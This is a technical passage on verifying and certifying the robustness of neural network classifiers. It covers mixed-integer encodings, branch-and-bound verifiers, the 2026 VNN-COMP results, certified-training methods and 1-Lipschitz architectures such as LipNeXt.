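Verification can also be written as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake developed this approach in a 2019 paper. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a either 0 or 1.

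If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. The constraints describe the ReLU exactly, so minimising the margin subject to them gives the true minimum. Stable units need no binary variable, so a network with k unstable units has at most 2ᵏ combinations of binary values.

General-purpose solvers begin by letting each a take any value from 0 to 1. The constraints then describe the triangle relaxation from the previous section, so on the two-neuron network the solver starts from the same bound of −0.5. It then fixes one binary variable at a time. Narrower limits l and u help because they leave fewer units unstable and make the triangles smaller. α,β-CROWN uses this encoding for smaller networks and gets the limits from α-CROWN.

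### Branch and bound

On larger networks, solving a linear program for every case takes too long, so the leading verifiers instead compute linear bounds for many cases at once on a graphics processor. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The verifier keeps a queue of open cases, starting with only the original problem. It takes a case from the queue, computes a lower bound on the margin, and drops the case if the bound is positive. Otherwise it picks an unstable ReLU and adds two new cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. The open and dropped cases together always cover the whole perturbation set, so an empty queue proves robustness.

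For the two-neuron network, the procedure takes two splits:

| Case | Margin in this case | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ | −0.5 |
| h₁ inactive | 2.5 − h₂ | 0.5 |
| h₁ active | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ − h₂ | −0.5 |
| h₁ active, h₂ inactive | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| h₁ active, h₂ active | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

The first split settles the inactive case and leaves the active one open. Splitting the active case on h₂ settles both halves. The three final cases all have a bound of 0.5, the true minimum.

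In this example, the bounds hold even if the verifier ignores which part of the square each case covers, but often it needs that information. The margin 0.2 + 2 ReLU(x) − x for x in [−1, 1], for instance, equals 0.2 + |x|, so it is never below 0.2. It is 0.2 + x in the active case and 0.2 − x in the inactive case. Over the whole interval, each of these expressions falls to −0.8, so a verifier that ignores which part of the interval each case covers can't verify either case and has no unit left to split.

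The bound does not yet use the condition that x ≥ 0 in the active case. β-CROWN, which gives the tool the second half of its name, adds such conditions using multipliers, as with cutting planes. In the active case it subtracts βx from the margin, with β ≥ 0, and β = 1 gives a bound of 0.2. The inactive case works the same way with the sign reversed. (A lower slope of ½ would prove this small example without a split, but slopes alone are not enough in general.) The verifier tunes the multipliers together with the slopes. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed, the best multipliers give the exact minimum, which makes the search complete.

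The number of cases depends on how far the first bound is below zero. Suppose each split raises the bound by 0.1 in both new cases. Starting from −1, the verifier needs about ten rounds of splitting and a thousand cases. Starting from −2, it needs a million cases, and from −4, a trillion. Real searches are less regular, but this exponential growth is why an instance tends to finish quickly or not at all, and why a tighter bound can be worth much more computation per case.

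Successful searches can be small. Ren and colleagues recorded α,β-CROWN's searches on five small image classifiers and report tree sizes of 163 to 2,535 cases, whereas splitting every combination of 20 units would produce over a million. They also found that the bound held steady or rose in at least 96.6% of the steps from a case to one of its subcases. It can fall because the search for slopes may settle on worse lines. Because the bound rarely falls, their method fixes several ReLUs at once, skips the cases in between, and goes back if it has jumped too far. On 500 problems, this reduced average running time by 17% to 30%.

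Cases already proved can also help with the rest. Let a₁ = 1 mean that unit 1 is active and a₁ = 0 that it is inactive, and likewise for a₂. If the verifier has proved the case with unit 1 active and unit 2 inactive, no counterexample lies there, so it can impose a₁ ≤ a₂ on the remaining search. α,β-CROWN derives its BICCOS cuts from proved cases in this way. In 2025, the tool's developers added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and narrows the limits on hidden units. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), it can cut both problem size and running time by more than half when the task is to verify that a neural controller keeps a system stable.

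A verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving every range once gives 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² for a small colour photograph. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. The 2025 report lists seven tools and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 instances in total. The organisers ran every tool on rented Amazon servers of equal cost. Each team chose one of three server types, one with 64 processor cores and two with fewer cores and a graphics processor. Ten of the 13 tools used the same type, which had a 24-gigabyte graphics processor.

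Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which under the rules should total at most six hours. The limits ranged from 20 seconds per instance for a text benchmark to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image classifier. Tools get no bonus for speed. If two tools disagree about whether a property holds, the organisers accept the claim that it fails only if the tool supplies a counterexample that they can confirm by running the network on it. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others get a proportionate share, so the maximum for the regular track is 2,400.

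| Tool | Main approach | Score | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Branch and bound with linear bounds and cutting planes | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | Several methods, including branch and bound on a graphics processor | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | Branch and bound with zonotopes, sets that record how values depend on shared inputs | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT search with clause learning | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
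| SuperSimple | An attack and linear bounds, without splitting | 665.3 | 1,551 |

The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. It solved only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, which builds on papers going back to 2018, and had no penalties for wrong answers in the regular track. Vibecheck largely combines published techniques, though its developers think its branch-and-bound solver may be new. Both developers are specialists, and their older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh. The result suggests that a coding agent can now do much of the engineering that used to separate the leading tools from the rest, at least when experts direct it.

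α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the regular track, but this is not the share of ordinary verification problems that it can solve. One benchmark of tiny text classifiers supplied 1,080 of the 3,373 instances, and the winner solved all of them. Without that benchmark, its share is 91%.

The proposers also selected instances in ways that make the benchmarks harder than a random sample of inputs. For image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they took random test images and removed those that basic CROWN could already prove. For vision transformers, they also removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. Another benchmark uses networks trained to be certifiable and draws 30% of its instances from problems that α,β-CROWN had previously failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. However, proposers usually set network sizes and perturbation radii so that current tools have a chance of solving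 the instances.

The tools' developers propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24, and the participants vote on which ones enter the regular track. Wooding (2026), *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, set the vote for 29 May and the deadline for final tool scripts for 30 June, which left participants a month to tune their tools. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

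### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, as the winner's results show:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice networks, built from a set of linear functions | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators with a network that checks the image | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
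| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters mainly affects how much computation one bound takes. The number of bounds depends on how many units are unstable and how much their relaxations weaken the result. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its properties allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves most units stable. Other properties allow changes to as many as all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues don't break down the results by the number of pixels changed, but the running times fall into two groups. α,β-CROWN finished most of the 18 proofs in less than half a minute each, and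 three took about 18 minutes each.

Relusplitter, another of the benchmarks, isolates the effect of unstable units. Its authors take a network and rewrite it so that it computes the same function with more of them. To see how this is possible, suppose the input z of a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3. The unit is stable and simply outputs z. But z also equals

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

and both of these units are unstable. The function and its robustness are unchanged, but the verifier now has two more units to relax or split. On a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, SuperSimple solved 52 of 120 instances and PyRAT 94. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120.

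The type of unit matters too. One benchmark consists of traffic-sign classifiers with binary units, which output only +1 or −1. The tools found counterexamples for 36 of its 45 instances, but no tool proved any instance robust.

Proofs also tend to take longer than counterexamples. On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN usually found a counterexample in a little over a second, while most of its proofs took 20 to 40 seconds. It failed to resolve 23 of the 200 instances within the 100-second limit.

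Exact verification has become much faster on ACAS Xu, a benchmark of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. In the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues' runs on these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN needed less than three seconds for most of them. Faster hardware accounts for part of the gain, since the current tools run on graphics processors.

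### Transformers

The vision transformers in the competition are far smaller than those in commercial use. They have two or three layers, classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and use a simpler form of normalisation than usual, which makes them easier to verify. Each pixel value may change by at most 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Even so, they account for 77 of the 209 regular-track instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved.

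The difficulty comes from attention, which a transformer uses to weigh the parts of its input against each other. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, then applies the softmax function, which involves exponentials and a division. One split makes a ReLU linear in each case, but no number of splits does this for a product. Suppose x and y both range over [−1, 1]. The tightest linear lower bounds on xy are x + y − 1 and −x − y − 1, and at x = y = 0 both give −1 where the true value is 0. Splitting the range of x at zero reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.5, and further splits shrink it without ever reaching zero. α,β-CROWN uses an extension called GenBaB to split on such operations. If the smallest margin is clearly above zero, enough splits will prove it, but the number of cases can be very large.

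ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, received credit for proving all 200 instances of a transformer benchmark in about one second each, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, received credit for 123. This is weak evidence that transformers of this size are now easy to verify. The benchmark's proposers had removed the images with known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "robust" every time would have earned the same credit as ACT. Ladner and colleagues note that this version of the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

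GPT-type language models are much larger still, and none of the regular-track benchmarks includes a model that generates text. In 2026, the NeuralSAT team published "ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". An abstract domain is a way of describing sets of values, such as with intervals or zonotopes, so that a verifier can carry them through a network. Used alone, it gives bounds that may be too loose to settle the question. Text generation adds a further problem because a GPT model produces one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. A proof that a changed prompt leaves the next token the same covers only that token, so a guarantee for a whole answer would need a proof for every step.

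## Can networks be trained so that the proof succeeds?

Training can change a network so that a verifier has fewer cases to search. Certified training does this by including a verifier's bounds in the quantity that training minimises. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 2/255, it has raised the share of test images with a proof from almost none to about 65%. The resulting networks classify fewer unaltered images correctly than normally trained ones.

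### Robust but unprovable

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network hard to attack. Each step uses an attack such as PGD to alter the training images, then adjusts the network's weights to classify the altered images correctly. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 this way. It classified 72% of test images correctly under strong attacks at radius 2/255. But a complete verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, proved none of the first ten images robust. De Palma tested 500 images on a similar network and could certify 1.2% of them.

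Adversarial training uses only the individual points that the attack tries, so it does not directly tighten the bounds. Many ReLUs stay unstable, and the effects of large weights can cancel out in the real network but not in the bounds. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable units on MNIST by running 50 random inputs from around each image through the network. Adversarial training left far fewer unstable units than ordinary training. At a radius of 0.1, training on interval bounds left about a third as many as the best adversarial method.

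### Training on the bound

Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy. If m_j is the score of the correct class minus the score of class j, the loss is

L = log(1 + Σ_j e^(−m_j)),

summed over the wrong classes. Robust training should minimise the largest value of L over the perturbation set, but computing that value is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training replaces it with the loss at the point x_adv that the attack found. Certified training uses lower bounds m̲_j on the margins instead:

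L_adv = log(1 + Σ_j e^(−m_j(x_adv))), L_cert = log(1 + Σ_j e^(−m̲_j)).

The true worst-case loss lies between the two.

The two-neuron network from earlier shows how their effects differ. Give x₂ an adjustable weight w between 0 and 1, so that the margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + wx₂) − ReLU(x₁ − wx₂). The true minimum is 0.5 for every such w, so the worst-case loss is always 0.47 and changing w cannot reduce it. The interval bound is 0.5 − 2w. At w = 1 it is −1.5, which gives a certified loss of 1.70. Minimising the certified loss shrinks w to zero, where the bound is exact and the proof succeeds. However, the output then no longer depends on x₂, which is harmful if x₂ carries information about the class.

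*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) traces interval training to two papers from 2018. Early versions were unstable, so developers began with ordinary training and raised the radius gradually over hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data). Better starting weights, an extra penalty term and batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, later shortened this schedule.

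### Why looser bounds can train better

Intervals are the loosest bounds in common use, but methods based on tighter relaxations have usually produced networks with lower certified accuracy than interval training, a result known as the paradox of certified training. CROWN-IBP combines the two kinds of bounds, using intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN's tighter linear bounds for the output.

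One explanation is discontinuity. CROWN's rule for the slope of a ReLU's lower line can switch it from 1 to 0. Suppose the margin is 0.5 + ReLU(z), with z between −1 and u. At u = 1 the slope is 1 and the bound is −0.5. At u = 0.99 the slope is 0 and the bound jumps to 0.5. The interval bound is 0.5 in both cases. With CROWN, a tiny change in the weights can therefore change the loss abruptly, and gradient descent works poorly because it relies on small steps having predictable effects. A related explanation is sensitivity. Even where a tighter bound is continuous, it can change so sharply with the weights that the gradient is a poor guide to the next step.

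Regularisation, meaning pressure towards simpler networks, is also part of the answer. Interval training constrains the weights until intervals are nearly as tight as the best possible bounds, as in the example when w reaches zero. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) cite evidence in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training on other relaxations does not have this effect. How loose intervals are on an ordinary network therefore matters less than how much training can tighten them.

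The paradox that tighter relaxations can train worse networks than intervals does not always hold. In Mao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP certified 57.1% of images at radius 2/255, against 56.0% for interval training. At 8/255, it certified 32.6%, against 35.3% for interval training. Others have tried smoothing the loss so that tight relaxations train better, but according to Mao and colleagues, intervals are still the most effective choice.

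### Using intervals more sparingly

The constraints that make intervals tight also limit what the network can compute. Recent methods weaken them by combining intervals with attacks.

SABR applies interval bounds to a small box instead of the whole perturbation set. It runs an attack, places a box of radius λε around the point found, shifts the box if necessary to fit inside the perturbation set, and computes the interval loss there. In the two-neuron network with w = 1, suppose the attack finds (1, 0) and λ is 0.1. The box is then [0.8, 1] × [−0.1, 0.1], both hidden units are at most 1.1, and the bound is 0.3, which is much closer to the true minimum of 0.5 than the bound of −1.5 for the full square.

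SABR's loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, because the box covers only part of the perturbation set and the attack may have missed the worst point. This can't cause a false certificate, since a sound verifier checks the trained network over the full set.

MTL-IBP keeps the full set but gives the interval loss only part of the weight:

L = (1 − α) L_adv + α L_IBP, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is interval training. Raising α makes proofs easier but usually lowers clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images. Lowering α can also raise certified accuracy at first, because the network classifies more images correctly, but below some point the bounds become too loose and certified accuracy falls sharply.

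The best weight on the interval loss can be very small. De Palma used 0.004 for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. A small weight can still have a large effect because loose bounds produce very large losses. If the margin bound is −100, the interval loss is about 100, so a weight of 0.004 adds 0.4 to the total loss.

Mao and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 using the same architecture and verifier, and tuned each one. Ordinary training gave 91.3% clean accuracy.

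| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.7% | about 0 | 78.7% | about 0 |
| Interval bounds | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% | 57.1% | 48.3% | 32.6% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |

At the smaller radius, MTL-IBP gains 11 points of clean accuracy and 8 of certified accuracy over interval training. At the larger radius, it gains 6 points of clean accuracy and almost no certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues found that at small radii, networks with weaker constraints consistently had higher certified accuracy. At large radii they found no clear pattern, and relaxing the constraints in the wrong way could reduce certified accuracy.

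The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Of 10,000 MNIST test images, 93 had no certificate at radius 0.1 under any of six training methods, and 452 had none at 0.3. If the failures were independent, there would be almost no such images. Some inputs therefore seem hard for the whole family of methods, and switching from one method to another is unlikely to help with them.

Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing one version of each method is misleading, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched 300 settings per method and compared the best trade-offs they found. At 2/255, careful tuning raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy by nearly six points over the best published result. At 8/255, plain interval training and CROWN-IBP gave the best certified accuracy among networks with higher clean accuracy, which suggests that newer methods have made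 little progress there.

Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the same test images they use for their published results. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images instead, every method's trade-off curve was strictly worse.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certifiable ones, so two studies from 2026 used them as teachers in knowledge distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher. In these studies, the student and teacher have the same architecture.

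De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to match the teacher's features, the values in the last hidden layer. Its loss penalizes the distance between the teacher's features on the original image and the student's features across the perturbation set, and it estimates this distance with a mixture of attacks and interval bounds. The rest of the loss comes from CC-IBP, which is closely related to MTL-IBP but mixes the margins before computing the loss.

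Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, matches class probabilities instead. It replaces the adversarial term in MTL-IBP with a measure of how far the student's probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the original:

L = (1 − α) KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α L_IBP,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. This gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 90% to one class and 5% to another, the ideal difference between their scores is log(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9. The usual adversarial loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it always pushes for larger margins. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother.

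The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, and the ImageNet version has 1,000 classes and 64 × 64 pixel images. The CC-IBP and CC-Dist figures are De Palma's averages over six runs.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | CC-IBP, no teacher | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% / 63.5% | 81.6% / 64.4% | 79.2% / 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% / 34.9% | 55.2% / 35.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% |
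| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% / 26.5% | 43.9% / 27.6% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, 1/255 | 26.4% / 13.6% | 28.6% / 14.1% | not reported |

CC-Dist improves clean accuracy by 1 to 2.5 percentage points and certified accuracy by about one point or less. At 8/255, the gain in certified accuracy is within the variation between runs. These modest improvements are credible because De Palma trained the versions with and without a teacher using the same code.

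The ranking of the two distillation methods is less certain. When Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist themselves on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it certified 59.8% of images, compared with 64.6% for the network that De Palma compared with earlier methods. That 4.8-point gap is ten times AD-CERT's lead over De Palma's figure. Melis and colleagues say the main remaining difference was the teacher, and acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

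### How much depends on the random seed

The random seed used in training determines things like the initial weights and the order of the training images, and two seeds can give equally accurate networks with very different certified accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in images of Mars. Within each group, only the seed differed. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with five minutes for each.

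The MNIST networks were about 99.5% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. At a radius of 0.007, the verifier certified an average of 54% of images, with a standard deviation of 29 points. For the Mars networks, the standard deviation of the certified share was between 5 and 12 points, depending on the radius. Le and Cao surveyed eleven papers on improving certified robustness and found that none reported confidence intervals. They conclude that such results are unconvincing, because the largest improvement was 9.85 points.

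That conclusion goes too far, because Le and Cao used ordinary training. Their MNIST radii were below 0.01, compared with the usual 0.1, and they chose a range in which average certified accuracy falls from high to low, where small differences between networks affect the result most. Certified training appears much more consistent. De Palma's confidence intervals, from four to six runs per method, imply standard deviations below one point. An eight-point gain from a new training method is therefore unlikely to be luck, but a half-point lead based on one run per method could be.

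Picking the seed that gives the most certificates may not help either. Le and Cao split their test images in half and checked whether the networks with the most certificates on one half also had the most on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on the Mars images. Each half had only 50 images and the Mars networks differed less from each other, so chance may explain much of the weaker correlation.

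### The price

The loss of clean accuracy depends strongly on the radius. On MNIST at 0.1, Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network scored 99.2%, against 99.5% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the loss was about 12 points at 2/255 and 37 at 8/255. The problem at the larger radius may be partly specific to ReLU networks. SortNet, a network built to have a small Lipschitz constant, has similar clean accuracy at 8/255 but certifies 40.4% of images.

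Certified training also takes longer. On one GPU, De Palma's CIFAR-10 teacher took 37 minutes to train, while a CC-IBP network for radius 2/255 took 4.4 hours, mostly because it trained for 160 epochs instead of 30. Distillation added only a few minutes to the student's own training. On the reduced ImageNet, the student took 3.7 days and its teacher another 30 hours.

Verification can take longer than training. De Palma estimates that verifying the CC-Dist network takes about 30 hours on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, and two weeks on 50,000 images from the reduced ImageNet. At 8/255, CIFAR-10 takes three hours, probably because the larger α leaves less work for branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total for MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208 without changing which settings were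 best. They recommend that researchers design training methods for quick verification instead of using longer time limits to certify a few more images.

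## What can be certified in a single forward pass?

If a network's Lipschitz constant is known, a single forward pass is enough to certify a prediction, without a separate verifier. The constant is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input, so together with the output scores it gives a minimum distance from the input to the decision boundary. Certifying 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 30 hours with De Palma's verifier, but with a known constant it takes no longer than classifying them. It is hard to build an accurate network whose constant is both known and small.

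### From a score gap to a radius

Let F(x) be the list of class scores. Its Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 distance is the smallest L for which

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖₂ for all x and x′.

A change of length ε in the input therefore moves the list of scores by at most Lε. The shortest move that overturns the decision lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by equal amounts. If the gap between them is g, each has to move by g/2, and the list moves by √(g²/4 + g²/4) = g/√2. The decision is safe as long as Lε is smaller than that, so the certified radius is

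g/(√2 L).

With a gap of 1 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.71. The same argument works for other distances. For ℓ∞, Brau and colleagues give the radius as g/(2L).

Using the last layer's weights sometimes gives a larger certified radius. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) proves that if the network before the last layer is 1-Lipschitz (L ≤ 1), the margin between two classes can't change faster than the length of the difference between their weight vectors. For the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), that length is 0.89, so a margin of 1 certifies a radius of 1.12 against the other class.

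Most papers test at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, where certification requires a gap of 0.2 when L = 1. At this radius, an attacker can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.65 of a step each.

### Why the product of layer norms fails

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard, even for two-layer ReLU networks. A certificate needs only an upper bound on L, which is easy to get by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers. The constant of a weight layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1, so the product of the spectral norms bounds L for the whole network. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), one of the first papers on adversarial examples,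 already computed these norms layer by layer.

For ordinary networks, the product is far too large. Scaman and Virmaux trained a ten-layer network with only two inputs so that a grid search could estimate its true Lipschitz constant well. The estimate was about 17, but the product was 19,248. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 36 million. With that bound, a score gap of 10 certifies a radius of 0.0000002.

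The product is exact only if each layer most stretches the direction that the layer before it stretched most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Without ReLUs, the pair of layers returns every input unchanged, so L = 1, but the product of the norms is 100. With five such pairs, L is still 1, but the bound is ten billion.

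This can't happen if every layer preserves length. A matrix Q that preserves length is orthogonal, meaning QᵀQ = I, and acts as a rotation or reflection. It stretches no direction more than any other, and its Lipschitz constant is 1, so the product of the constants is exactly 1 for any number of such layers.

A large margin does not ensure robustness if the network's Lipschitz constant is also large. Around one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

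### Orthogonal and near-orthogonal layers

Ordinary gradient descent does not keep a weight matrix orthogonal, so most methods train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute the layer's orthogonal weights from it.

Two of them start from A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning its transpose is −A. The matrix exponential exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. The Cayley transform (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ is also orthogonal and requires one matrix inversion instead of an infinite series. With two features, A has one free parameter t. The exponential rotates by t radians, and the Cayley transform rotates by 2 arctan t in the opposite direction.

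Convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights (the kernel) at every position in an image, are harder to make orthogonal. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) describes the main solutions. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) computes the exponential series by applying a convolution repeatedly, stopping after 5 terms in training and 12 in use. SOC is slower in use because every layer repeats this process. The Cayley method moves to the Fourier domain, where a convolution that wraps around the image edges becomes a separate matrix for each frequency, and makes each matrix orthogonal. It is slow to train on large images because they have more frequencies, and so more matrices to invert.

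Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), which Prach and Lampert (2022) introduced in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, need neither a series nor an inversion. They divide column i of a weight matrix P by

√(Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ),

which guarantees a spectral norm of at most 1. For example, the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have length 1 and inner product 0.6, so AOL divides both by √1.6. The result preserves length in one direction and halves it in the perpendicular one. If the columns are perpendicular, nothing is lost and the result is exactly orthogonal. Training on a loss that rewards large margins tends to bring the weights close to this case.

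The convex potential layer (CPL) includes the activation function and a direct connection from input to output:

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. With one input, W = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope is always 1 or −1. SLL, a later variant, replaces the spectral norm with a rescaling like AOL's.

The training loss has to make the margins large, because none of these constructions does. It typically subtracts an offset of about √2ε from the correct class's score, so that the network must score the correct class above every other class by at least that much.

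### Why the activation function matters

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it zeroes negative values, which reduces the signal's norm. Suppose a network with layers of norm 1 has to compute |x|. The first layer can map x to (x, −x)/√2. After the ReLUs, one entry is |x|/√2 and the other is zero, so an output layer of norm 1 can recover only |x|/2. The margins and certified radii are therefore half what they would be if the network could output |x|.

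MaxMin, the usual replacement, sorts numbers in pairs, larger first. This only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the vector's length. In the example, it gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and adding these two values with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 gives exactly |x|. The direct connection in CPL is another remedy. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz networks with such connections can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region, even if they use ReLU.

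Even with better activations, fitting the training data generally seems to be a bigger problem for 1-Lipschitz networks than generalising from it, according to *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023). That is a reason to make the networks larger, but the computation needed to keep layers orthogonal had made this difficult.

### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) presented Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. Most earlier ones had fewer than 100 million.

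Its first idea is to train orthogonal matrices directly. An ordinary gradient step would move the weights X out of the set of orthogonal matrices, so the optimiser removes the part of the gradient that points out of the set. It uses the rest to form a small skew-symmetric matrix A and replaces X with X exp(A). The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is a product of orthogonal matrices, so X stays in the set. With two features, each step rotates the weights by a small angle.

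The exponential normally takes a lot of computation, but large networks train with small steps. If the size of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, LipNeXt approximates the exponential as I + A + A²/2. Multiplying this by its transpose gives I + A⁴/4, so the error in squared length is less than two parts in a million. LipNeXt uses more terms for larger steps and the exact exponential for steps of size 1 or more.

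These errors accumulate, so after each pass through the training data the optimiser replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Every few steps it also returns to an earlier X and applies half of the combined update since then, which steadies training. It doesn't average the old and new matrices because an average of orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal. For example, the average of a quarter turn left and a quarter turn right is the zero matrix. Without either safeguard, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 falls by about one point.

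The second idea is to replace convolutions with shifts. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels (the numbers stored at each position in the image) but doesn't combine neighbouring positions. LipNeXt shifts a sixteenth of the channels one pixel in each of the four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so the shift only rearranges numbers and preserves the vector's length exactly. A learned signal added to each position makes the positions distinguishable. Each block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts them, multiplies by Rᵀ and another orthogonal matrix, and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 73.2% to 53.6% without the shift, and to 67.4% if every channel is shifted.

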